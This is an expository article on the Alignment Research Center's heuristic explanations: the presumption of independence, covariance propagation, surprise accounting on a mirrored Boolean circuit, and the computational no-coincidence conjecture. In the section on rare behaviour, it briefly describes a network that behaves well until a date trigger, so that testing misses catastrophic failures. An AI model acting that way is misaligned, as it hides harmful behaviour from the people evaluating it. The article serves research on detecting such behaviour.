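# Heuristic explanations of circuit and neural network computations, and how far they scale

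## Explaining an output without checking every input

A heuristic explanation estimates what a computation does from the structure found in it, assuming by default that there is no other structure. This requires neither a proof nor running the computation on every possible input. The idea comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping advanced AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions and hopes eventually to apply the idea to large neural networks. Mathematicians and physicists have long reasoned this way informally. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked what formal rules for such reasoning might look like.

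The question is always what the average output of a circuit or network is over a given distribution of inputs, and why it has that value.

### Circuits and networks

A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates, wired together in a fixed order, that compute with bits, which are either 1 (TRUE) or 0 (FALSE). An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. A NOT gate flips its input. If the input bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the circuit's average output is the probability that it outputs 1.

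A neural network does the same kind of step-by-step work on real numbers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to every number in the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average of each output when the inputs are Gaussian (normally distributed). That average matters in practice because the output can be a loss, which measures how badly the network did, and training a network means reducing its average loss.

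### Brute force, sampling and proof

The most direct method, brute force, is to run the computation on every possible input and average the results. This gives an exact answer, but it takes 2^n runs for n input bits. A circuit with 8 inputs needs 256 runs, and a circuit with 256 inputs needs about 10^77, which no computer will ever complete. A network that takes real numbers as input has infinitely many possible inputs, so they can't all be run.

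Monte Carlo sampling runs the computation on N randomly drawn inputs and averages the results. The mean squared error of the estimate (the average squared difference from the true value) equals the variance of a single output divided by N. It falls as 1/N however many inputs the computation has, which largely explains why sampling is the usual way to evaluate neural networks. Each further decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs. For the networks that Wu and colleagues study, one run takes on the order of n² operations when each layer has n numbers, and a mean squared error of ε² requires about 1/ε² runs, so the total is on the order of n²/ε² operations.

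Sampling gives statistical confidence. If a circuit outputs 1 on each of a thousand random inputs, its average output is very probably close to 1. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because no overlooked consideration can overturn it.

Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a circuit outputs 1 with a small probability p, the typical error after N samples is about √(p/N), which is at least as large as p until N exceeds 1/p. Telling a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples. Sampling also doesn't explain why a circuit behaves as it does. If someone scrambled the circuit cryptographically so that nobody could follow its workings, sampling would return the same estimate. We infer that the untried inputs behave like the ones we tried, without examining why they would.

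A formal proof examines a network's internals and reaches a certain conclusion, but it has to account for every interaction in the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour being explained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with two neurons in an image-recognition network. Both respond to curves, and the later one takes input from the earlier one. The weights between them make it plausible that the later neuron gets its behaviour from the earlier one. To prove anything about the later neuron, however, one must also rule out other neurons cancelling the signal. Each interaction adds an error term, and because the proof must allow for the worst case of each, the guaranteed bound grows looser as they add up. ARC judges, but does not prove, that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long run.

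Any true statement about the outputs of a finite circuit with n input bits can be proved by checking all 2^n inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept this proof as an explanation but call it a bad one, because each of its 2^n steps seems to work out by coincidence. ARC later developed this intuition into surprise accounting, which scores an explanation in bits.

### Assuming no structure

Much of what a proof would have to show is the absence of structure, which is notoriously hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that the digit 0 makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. The best guess is still 1/10, because the digits have no known pattern and so one treats them as uniformly random. A heuristic explanation makes this kind of assumption openly. It gives a best guess based on the structure somebody has pointed out, and assumes there is no further structure, which a proof would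 have to rule out.

For products of quantities, the default takes a precise form that Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, estimate

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y],

where E stands for the average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The rule is a starting point that anyone may overturn by showing a connection between X and Y.

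A heuristic argument can estimate the probability that some 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros, although brute force could never check this and a proof either way seems far out of reach. SHA-256 is a hash function, a circuit designed to produce 256 output bits with no visible relation to its input. If we treat the inputs to each operation as independent, essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random, so each output bit is 0 half of the time. If we also treat the output bits as independent, a given input yields all zeros with probability 2^−256. Finally, if we treat the 2^256 different inputs as independent, the probability that at least one yields all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256), or about 63 per cent.

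### A circuit with two inputs

A circuit small enough to check by hand shows how the default can fail. Let a and b be independent fair bits, and take the circuit

(a AND b) AND (a OR b).

Each input has an average of 1/2. The presumption of independence gives a AND b an average of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An OR gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so a OR b has an average of 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Both figures are exact because a and b are independent. Multiplying these two averages for the final gate gives 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

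| a | b | a AND b | a OR b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true average is 1/4. The estimate went wrong at the last gate, whose two inputs both depend on a and b. Whenever a AND b is 1, a OR b must also be 1, so the output is just a AND b. Pointing this out raises the estimate from 3/16 to 1/4.

An estimate that can be revised in this way is defeasible. 3/16 was a reasonable estimate only for someone who hadn't noticed the shared inputs. A correct proof never has to be withdrawn like this. The corrected argument here happens to be a proof, but a heuristic explanation generally accounts only for the structure found so far.

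Gate-by-gate multiplication can also overestimate. Christiano and colleagues work through a three-input circuit whose output is the XOR of two gates that share an input. The method gives 30/64, nearly twice the true value of 2/8. Its advantage is that it does one small calculation per gate, whereas the work of brute force doubles with every added input bit.

A heuristic argument can give a conclusion high probability and still need revision, because that probability accounts for the chance of an unlucky outcome but not for the possibility that the person making the argument has missed something. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If x being prime is treated as independent of x + 2 being prime, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes (pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime), and so infinitely many as N grows. Known corrections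 raise the count by about 30 per cent, mostly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. But the same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. This is false, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues model an algorithm for such reasoning on a proof verifier, a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof and either accepts it as a proof, accepts it as a disproof, or remains undecided. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formal expression for a number Y and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess for Y given those arguments. If there are no arguments, it returns a default. The 2022 paper wrote this guess as an expectation with a tilde over the E. *Towards a Law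 of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) changed the notation to G(Y | π) because the output is not literally an expected value. Here π stands for the arguments, also called advice, not the number.

In the two-input circuit, Y is the average output. The estimator G gives 3/16 for Y with no arguments, and 1/4 when given the argument π that a AND b implies a OR b. An estimator only incorporates the arguments it receives, so π has to be found separately, and the estimate is no more sophisticated than the arguments supplied.

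The 2024 paper gives an example with more steps, in which the quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, the best guess for each of the 20 digits is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78. The first proof was valid but moved the estimate away from the truth, so adding a valid argument doesn't always improve the estimate. Someone who chose the arguments to mislead could cause a much larger error.

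The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs, so that a proof that Y is at least 0 can always keep the estimate of Y from going negative. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, nor should repeating or reordering the arguments. The estimator should also presume that quantities are independent when nothing suggests a connection. Each property seems modest, but the paper reports no known estimator with all six.

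### Covariance propagation

In the two-input circuit, a person noticed the connection between the gates, but an algorithm can find many such connections mechanically. The covariance of X and Y measures how much they vary together. It equals E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which the presumption of independence sets to zero. Covariance propagation goes through the computation step by step, keeping an estimated mean for every value and an estimated covariance for every pair of values.

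For bits, a AND b is the product ab, and a OR b is a + b − ab. Using the means and variances of a and b, we can calculate that these two gates have a covariance of 1/16. Adding this to the estimate that assumes independence gives 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4, the correct probability that both gates output 1. The calculation doesn't require noticing that a AND b implies a OR b.

Means and covariances do not determine the result when three or more values interact, so the procedure still requires a guess. It treats the values as jointly Gaussian, which assumes they have no dependence beyond pairwise correlations. This assumption fails in the circuit (a AND (a XOR b)) AND b. The values a, b and a XOR b are pairwise uncorrelated, so covariance propagation multiplies their averages of 1/2 and estimates a 1/8 probability that the circuit outputs 1. But a XOR b is 0 whenever a and b are both 1, so the circuit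 never outputs 1. Detecting this kind of dependence requires tracking cumulants, which extend mean and covariance to larger groups of variables.

In a neural network, the same method tracks means and covariances layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix transforms them exactly, but the activation functions require an approximation because they turn Gaussian values into non-Gaussian ones. A circuit with m gates has on the order of m² pairs to track. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe a sparse version, in which the advice π lists the pairs worth tracking and the algorithm sets all other covariances to zero. On small random circuits and shallow networks, they found full covariance propagation often much more reasonable than propagating means alone, though they offered this as an intuitive claim. They also noted that it is easy to build circuits on which the method does worse than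 no estimate at all.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Developers judge large neural networks mainly by running them on many examples, which can miss rare behaviour. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that if an AI system does nothing harmful in a million test samples, its rate of harmful behaviour cannot be much more than one in a million. But a system that does something catastrophic once in a billion cases would very probably pass the same test. Xu also described a system that checks the date and behaves well until day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, no number of samples from those days will reveal the problem, even though the network contains the date check.

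ARC wants to use a network's internal structure to estimate its outputs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* presents heuristic arguments as a third option beside interpretability, which aims at explanations that people can understand, and formal verification, which requires proof. A heuristic argument would be formal enough for a machine to check but would not have to be certain or readable by humans. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) narrows the programme to a more concrete goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output, and calls the belief behind this goal the matching sampling principle.

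The presumption of independence is also least reliable for rare events. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls placed at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each set moving at one metre per second in a random direction. If the balls are treated as independent, each soon has almost exactly even odds of being on either half, and the remaining bias to the left shrinks exponentially with time. But all 15 balls might start well spaced and moving almost parallel to the dividing line, so that they never collide and are still on the left after t seconds. The probability of this shrinks only as 1/t^15, so at long times it accounts for most of the bias, and the independent estimate misses it. This barely affects the estimate that a ball has a 50 per cent chance of being on the left, but it makes any estimate of the bias itself badly wrong. The probability of a rare failure in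 a neural network could easily be like the bias, a small quantity that depends mostly on cases the independence assumption leaves out.

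## A Boolean circuit that always outputs TRUE

In 2024 Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, built a small circuit to show how one might score competing explanations. Its two halves take the same 8 input bits. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the four results, and one gate combines the last two. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The other gates are a mix of ANDs and ORs, and some of their inputs pass through a NOT gate. The circuit outputs TRUE on every input, although the arrangement of its gates looks random.

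Logicians call a formula that is true for every setting of its variables a tautology. Christiano and colleagues describe heuristic circuit evaluation as a generalisation of checking tautologies, since it estimates how likely a formula is to be true on a random input. A computer can confirm that Hilton's circuit is a tautology by running all 256 cases. Hilton uses the example to examine why the circuit is a tautology, and how much of the reason a given explanation captures.

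### Surprise in bits

When an event with probability P happens, its surprise is −log₂ P bits. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, and a certain event carries none. *Leveraged Learning* (2026), a paper on measuring learning in bits, uses the same definition and points out that the surprises of independent events add because their probabilities multiply.

Surprise accounting is ARC's method for scoring explanations with this measure:

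total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation reflects how many things about the circuit had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to fit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation. ARC likens these two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it proves. Length and tightness have different units, but both surprise terms are in bits, so they can be added, and a lower total means a better explanation. A longer explanation is therefore better if it reduces the second term by more than it increases the first.

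To measure an explanation in bits, Hilton compares the circuit with a reference class of random circuits that have the same wiring. Each two-input gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire into such a gate has a NOT on it half the time. Relative to this reference class, specifying which of two possibilities holds for a gate or a pair of wires takes 1 bit.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits, one for each case that a brute-force proof has to check.

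### The final OR gate

The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND, which takes 1 bit to state. An OR gate with independent fair inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

This uses the presumption of independence at the final gate, even though both halves depend on the same inputs. The next explanation partly corrects that mistake.

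### The pattern of NOT gates

Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the same position in the bottom half. For the 8 pairs of wires that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT. For the other 7 pairs, including the pair that enters the final OR gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Noticing this adds 15 bits, one for each pair, which brings the surprise of the explanation to 16 bits.

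The pattern makes matching wires anticorrelated, so when one carries a 1, the other tends to carry a 0. ARC gives correlations of −1, −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 for successive layers and leaves the precise argument to the reader.

Let a and b be the inputs to a gate in the top half, after any NOTs, and let a′ and b′ be the matching inputs in the bottom half. Because a AND b equals ab and a OR b equals a + b − ab, the two always add up to a + b. The explanation doesn't yet mention which gates are ANDs, so both types are equally likely. Averaged over the two types, the output of the top gate is (a + b)/2, and the output of the bottom gate is (a′ + b′)/2. Since the types of the two gates are independent, the covariance of their outputs is the covariance of these averages:

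¼ [Cov(a, a′) + Cov(a, b′) + Cov(b, a′) + Cov(b, b′)].

The two middle terms are zero because a and b′ come from different inputs, as do b and a′. If the remaining two covariances both equal c, the result is c/2. Every wire has an average of 1/2 and therefore a variance of 1/4, so the correlation halves along with the covariance. Applying NOT to both wires of a pair reverses the sign of their covariance twice, which leaves it unchanged.

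At the first layer of gates, a′ = 1 − a, so a and a′ have a correlation of −1. The correlation is −0.5 for the wires entering the second layer, −0.25 for those entering the third, and −0.125 for the two wires entering the final OR gate.

ARC roughly explains the halving by saying that a pair of gates preserves the anticorrelation if their types differ and eliminates it if their types match. In the first layer, this is exactly right when averaged over pairs of ANDs and pairs of ORs. Two AND gates with exactly opposite inputs still have a correlation of −1/3, as do two OR gates. But two ANDs both tend to output 0 and two ORs both tend to output 1, so mixing the two cases cancels the anticorrelation. In later layers, ARC's explanation is only approximate, although the anticorrelation averaged over all combinations of gate types still halves exactly.

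The final OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are 0. If the inputs were independent, this would happen with probability 0.25. Their covariance is −0.125 × 0.25 = −0.03125, which lowers the probability to 0.21875. The gate therefore outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

The extra 15 bits of explanation save about 15.08 bits, a net saving of only about 0.08 bits. The two numbers are this close only because of this circuit's size. With 4 inputs, the NOT pattern would add 7 bits to the explanation and save fewer than 2, while with 16 inputs it would add 31 bits and save about 1,950.

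### The pattern of AND and OR gates

Each AND gate in the top half also corresponds to an OR gate in the bottom half, and each OR gate in the top half to an AND gate in the bottom half. There are 7 such pairs, so noticing this takes 7 more bits.

With this addition the explanation becomes a proof. De Morgan's laws state that

NOT (a AND b) = (NOT a) OR (NOT b),
NOT (a OR b) = (NOT a) AND (NOT b).

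In the leftmost layer, each wire in the bottom half carries the opposite of its counterpart in the top half. If a gate in the bottom half receives the opposites of the matching top gate's inputs and is the other type (AND or OR), it outputs the opposite value by De Morgan's laws. A NOT on both wires, or on neither, keeps the values opposite. Applying this layer by layer shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two outputs is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE. The surprise given the explanation is now zero, for a total of 23 bits.

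| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Probability of TRUE | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and NOT pattern | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR, NOT pattern and gate pattern | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

A final OR gate doesn't prove that a circuit always outputs TRUE, because most circuits that end in an OR gate output FALSE on some input. Adding the pattern of NOTs doesn't prove it either. The two-input circuit (a AND b) OR ((NOT a) AND (NOT b)) has both features, but it outputs FALSE whenever a and b differ. The two explanations' estimates, 0.75 and 0.78125, are averages over all the circuits that fit each description, including Hilton's, for which the true figure is 1.

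The gate-by-gate multiplication of the previous section would also give the wrong probability for this circuit, but the error arises only at the last step. The method is exact within each half because neither half uses any input twice. If the top half outputs TRUE with probability p, the bottom half does so with probability 1 − p. The last step treats the halves as independent and gives 1 − p(1 − p), which is less than the correct probability of 1.

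### The same explanation for larger circuits

The example extends to any number of inputs n. Each half then has n − 1 gates with two incoming wires apiece, so there are 2(n − 1) pairs of wires inside the halves and one more pair at the final gate. The full explanation costs 1 bit for the final OR, 2n − 1 bits for the NOT pattern and n − 1 bits for the gate pattern, which makes

1 + (2n − 1) + (n − 1) = 3n − 1 bits.

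This is 23 bits for 8 inputs, compared with 256 for brute force, and 191 bits for 64 inputs, compared with 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹). The totals for the two partial explanations still roughly double with each added input, because both explanations leave some surprise in every output.

The larger circuit has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many to run, so one wouldn't know beforehand that its output is always TRUE. A reader raised this problem with Hilton and suggested starting from a random sample of inputs, which Hilton agreed was the most natural approach. One can look for the best explanation of why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99 per cent of inputs. That explanation will probably be the mirror pattern, which shows that the output is TRUE on every input. One can use the same scoring rule to estimate how large a sample this takes. If all m sampled outputs are TRUE, explaining them by the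 final OR gate takes a total of 1 + 0.415m bits, which exceeds the 191 bits of the full pattern once m reaches 458.

Hilton made the circuit's structure easy to find. He chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, copied that half, negated the copy with De Morgan's laws, and joined the two halves with an OR gate. He knew the pattern before he scored it, and his diagram puts matching gates in matching positions. Someone given the same gates as an unordered list would first have to work out which ones belonged together. Surprise accounting compares explanations that somebody has already found. ARC hopes to find explanations for neural networks by gradient descent. Some circuits may have structure with no short description.

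### When to stop looking

Even if an explanation's total surprise is low, another explanation's may be lower. ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of very small trained networks, accordingly defines fully understanding a network as having an estimate of its performance whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

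We can directly count the bits of selection in Hilton's circuit. A circuit in the reference class has 15 gates and 30 wires leading into them, so it takes 45 bits to specify. Hilton chose 7 gates and 14 NOTs at random, which used 21 bits, and his construction fixed the other 24. One of those 24 doesn't affect the output, because the circuit would also always output TRUE with NOTs on both wires into the final gate. The remaining 23 match the 23 bits of the explanation.

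Hilton concluded that there was no further structure to exploit, unless his construction was accidentally redundant or a pattern had arisen by chance. The construction was in fact redundant. De Morgan's laws let us move every NOT gate back to the inputs, swapping AND and OR whenever a NOT passes through a gate. The procedure is the same for every circuit in the class and never changes the output. ARC adds no bits for this kind of rewriting, because it doesn't depend on the parameters of the particular model. In the rewritten circuit, we only need to check that the 8 pairs of input wires differ, that the 7 pairs of gates have opposite types, and that the final gate is an OR. These checks take 16 bits instead of 23. The other 7 bits were used to check that the NOTs inside the two halves match pair by pair, which isn't necessary as long as the gates before them compensate.

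A long explanation, such as a lookup table, is good enough when no other explanation has a lower total of length and surprise. Listing all 256 outputs takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so its total is no better than that of having no explanation. This is a poor result for Hilton's circuit because the mirror pattern has a much lower total. If someone had instead chosen the 256 outputs by tossing coins, the tosses would be the entire reason for the outputs, and the table would be as good an explanation as any. ARC applies the same test to a neural network that has memorised facts. A lookup table is an acceptable explanation of that network unless one based on how the network generalises has a lower total.

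A hash function has a short description, but nobody knows how to predict its outputs from that description without running it. ARC expects no explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random. Such an explanation can be the best available without being a proof, and new arguments can still revise it. Christiano and colleagues consider the probability that SHA-256 outputs all zeros. They note that it is easy to find arguments that shift the estimate by around 2^−256, but that an argument shifting it by 2^−128 would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

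### Scoring the outputs as independent

The reference class contains only 2⁴⁵ circuits, all equally likely, so any behaviour that one of them shows has a probability of at least 2⁻⁴⁵ and a surprise of at most 45 bits. The figure of 256 bits is higher because it was calculated as if the outputs were 256 independent coin tosses, which is far from true for these circuits.

The actual surprise is much smaller, and we can calculate it. Take a pair of matching wires, and let r be the probability that at least one of the two is TRUE whatever the inputs are. If both wires come straight from the same input, r = 1/2, because they achieve this only when exactly one has a NOT. Now let two such pairs enter a pair of matching gates:

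- Two AND gates never achieve it, because some input makes both FALSE.
- Two OR gates achieve it if either pair of incoming wires does, which has probability 2r − r².
- An AND and an OR achieve it only if both pairs do, which has probability r².

There are four equally likely combinations of gates, two of which mix an AND with an OR, so the average is (2r + r²)/4. Random NOTs on the outgoing wires don't change the average, since De Morgan's laws turn them into random choices that it already includes. Applying the formula three times gives 0.3125, 0.181 and 0.098. The final gate is an OR half the time, and a final AND gate can't always output TRUE.

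About 4.9 per cent of the circuits in the reference class, or one in 20, therefore always output TRUE, which corresponds to 4.3 bits of surprise. Most of these circuits are not mirrored. For example, (a OR b) OR ((NOT a) OR (NOT b)) always outputs TRUE even though its halves are not opposites. With 64 inputs, the proportion is still about one in 149, or 7.2 bits, while the mirror explanation takes 191 bits.

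If we scored every explanation with exact probabilities from the reference class, no explanation could lower the total, because the total would be the surprise of the explanation and the behaviour both holding, which can't be less than the surprise of the behaviour alone. The mirror pattern lowers the total from 256 bits to 23 only because the starting figure is calculated for someone who hasn't yet worked out what the wiring implies. This fits the purpose of a heuristic explanation, which is to correct a default guess. But it means a formal version of surprise accounting would need a rule for how much the person keeping score has already worked out.

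The calculation of r also suggests an explanation with less total surprise than the mirror pattern. In any circuit of this class, we can go through the pairs of wires and gates once and check that the final gate is an OR and that at least one of the two wires entering it is TRUE whatever the inputs are. *AlgZoo* counts surprise for a calculation in proportion to how surprising its result is, and about one random circuit in 20 would pass both checks, so the total is 4.3 bits. The result is still a proof. Hilton selected his circuit far more heavily than the behaviour required, so a match between total surprise and selection didn't show that he had found the best explanation.

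### The choice of reference class

The bit counts depend on which random circuits one has in mind. When a reader asked why the OR gate adds only 1 bit, Hilton replied that considering only AND and OR gates was somewhat arbitrary. He called this arbitrariness an obstacle to formalising both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting, and said that the core issue remained unresolved. If XOR gates were equally common, identifying a gate would take log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the full explanation would total about 27.7 bits.

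The same reader pointed out that an explanation also has to specify which gate it refers to. Picking one gate out of 15 takes about 3.9 bits. "The final gate" may take fewer because it is easy to describe, but how many fewer depends on the description language. The full pattern mostly avoids the need to specify gates because the same claim applies to every pair. If a circuit were mirrored everywhere except at one gate, the explanation would have to specify that gate.

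Hilton also counts no bits for the wiring, because his reference class includes only circuits whose two halves take the inputs in the same order. If the bottom half could take them in any order, there would be 8! = 40,320 orders. Swapping the two inputs of any of its 7 gates makes no difference, so this leaves 40,320/2⁷ = 315 distinct arrangements. Noticing that the two halves match would then take another 8.3 bits.

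None of these changes comes close to eliminating the gap between 23 bits and 107, but they do affect closer comparisons. The NOT pattern beats the final OR gate by less than a tenth of a bit, so almost any such change could reverse their order.

Philosophers of probability have long struggled with the same problem. To find the probability of a single event, one has to treat it as a member of some class, and different classes give different answers. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* discusses Hans Reichenbach's rule of taking the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. For a circuit whose gates are all known, the narrowest class contains only that circuit. Its statistics are its 256 outputs, and using them would leave nothing to explain. Surprise accounting avoids this by adding to the total surprise for each step that narrows the class, but it still needs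 a class to start from.

Starting from a Bayesian prior doesn't remove the choice either. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) argues that giving a Bayesian answer to such questions amounts to choosing a reference class. Accuracy depends on a similar choice in the 2024 work on heuristic estimators, where Christiano and colleagues define it as zero average error over a chosen distribution of expressions. The estimate of 0.75 is accurate in this sense over random circuits that end in an OR gate, but it is always 0.25 too low over mirrored circuits.

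Hilton wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes or combine several. He would even consider "subjective" classes that don't correspond to any precise prior. Nobody would then have to pick one class in advance. But two people could give the same explanation different scores, and the rule for when to stop looking would have no fixed number to compare with.

### Minimum description length

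Surprise accounting resembles some older ways of choosing between statistical models. The minimum description length principle picks the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and of the data given the model. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which ARC calls very similar to total surprise, also adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of fit. In bits, and up to a constant factor, it is

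(k/2) log₂ N − log₂ L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters, N is the number of observations and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. With 256 observations each parameter costs 4 bits. Hilton's two-way choices cost 1 bit each because they have only two possible values.

Hilton said that his method, surprise accounting, shares a basic idea with minimum description length but solves a different problem. Minimum description length selects a model for a dataset. For a dataset that pairs each of the 256 inputs with the output TRUE, it selects a circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE, or x₁ OR (NOT x₁) if the circuit has to consist of gates. Neither reveals anything about Hilton's circuit. Surprise accounting is used to explain why a given circuit behaves as it does.

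The two approaches are distinct, but they are closer if the data to be described are the circuit's gates rather than its outputs. Writing down an arbitrary member of the reference class takes 45 bits. Once we have stated the mirror pattern, 22 bits are enough for any circuit that follows it, because the top half and the final OR determine everything except whether the last two wires both have NOTs. This saves 23 bits, which equals the surprise of the explanation. The more improbable a pattern is in the reference class, the more it shortens the description of a circuit that has it.

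A later overview of ARC's research develops this connection, suggesting as a best guess that some form of compression is the right way to communicate structure to an estimator. It draws partly on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. This measure can't identify structure by itself, because a random string has a very long shortest program but no structure worth describing. The overview therefore also uses sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks like a random member. For Hilton's circuit, a suitable set would be the 2²² mirrored circuits that end in an OR gate. This set acts as a reference class derived from the circuit itself, and within it an output that is always TRUE is unsurprising.

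This replaces the choice of a reference class with the choice of a programming language, and the choice of language matters a good deal when the whole circuit takes only 45 bits to write down. A short program may also take far too long to run, so the overview suggests limiting the computation as well as the length. The overview describes many of these thoughts as half-baked and attributes this to ARC not fully understanding any non-trivial problem of this type.

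## Random reversible circuits and the no-coincidence conjecture

Hilton's circuit always outputs TRUE for a reason that takes a few lines to state. But he built that reason into the circuit, so the example doesn't show whether an equally surprising property that nobody designed would also have a short explanation.

Mathematicians tend to expect a reason in such cases. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) calls this the no-coincidence principle: when an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He uses it to explain why mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in random digits. If π weren't normal, there would have to be a reason, and almost every reason Gowers can imagine would have produced a visible bias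 within the first million digits.

One of his examples is e^(π√163), which equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925… and so lies within 10^−12 of a whole number. Number theory explains this apparent coincidence by giving a series for e^(π√163) whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are tiny.

The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians can explain this bias heuristically, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers also limits his principle to statements that are sufficiently natural.

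### The conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman published in 2025, states the idea as a mathematical conjecture about circuits. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and its confidence in its research programme rests partly on it. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

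The circuits are reversible, meaning they can be run backwards, because every gate sends different inputs to different outputs. An example is the Toffoli gate, which flips the third of its three bits when the first two are both 1. A reversible circuit C on 3n bits therefore permutes the 2^(3n) possible strings.

Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

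- For every C with the property P(C), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the circuit's size, so V cannot try all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. ARC suspects that the exact distribution of random circuits matters little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their bits well. It suggests, for example, n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions of three bits.

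### Why the property is surprising

Suppose that C behaves like a random permutation of the strings. Each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros then has a probability of 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so we expect about 2^n of them to do so. Treating the outputs as independent, the probability that none does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ exp(−2^n).

For n = 4, the circuit has 12 bits, and 256 inputs end in four zeros. About 16 of them should give outputs that also end in four zeros. The probability that none does is (15/16)^256, or about 1 in 15 million. For n = 10, this probability is about 10^−445.

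Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits of depth roughly proportional to n are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random permutations. A weaker result, that the circuits' outputs are nearly independent, is enough to make the property rare. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) cite a proof of this result by Gay and colleagues. If every pair of outputs were exactly independent, the number of inputs that break the property would have a mean of 2^n and a variance of about 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that no input breaks it would then be at most about 2^(−n).

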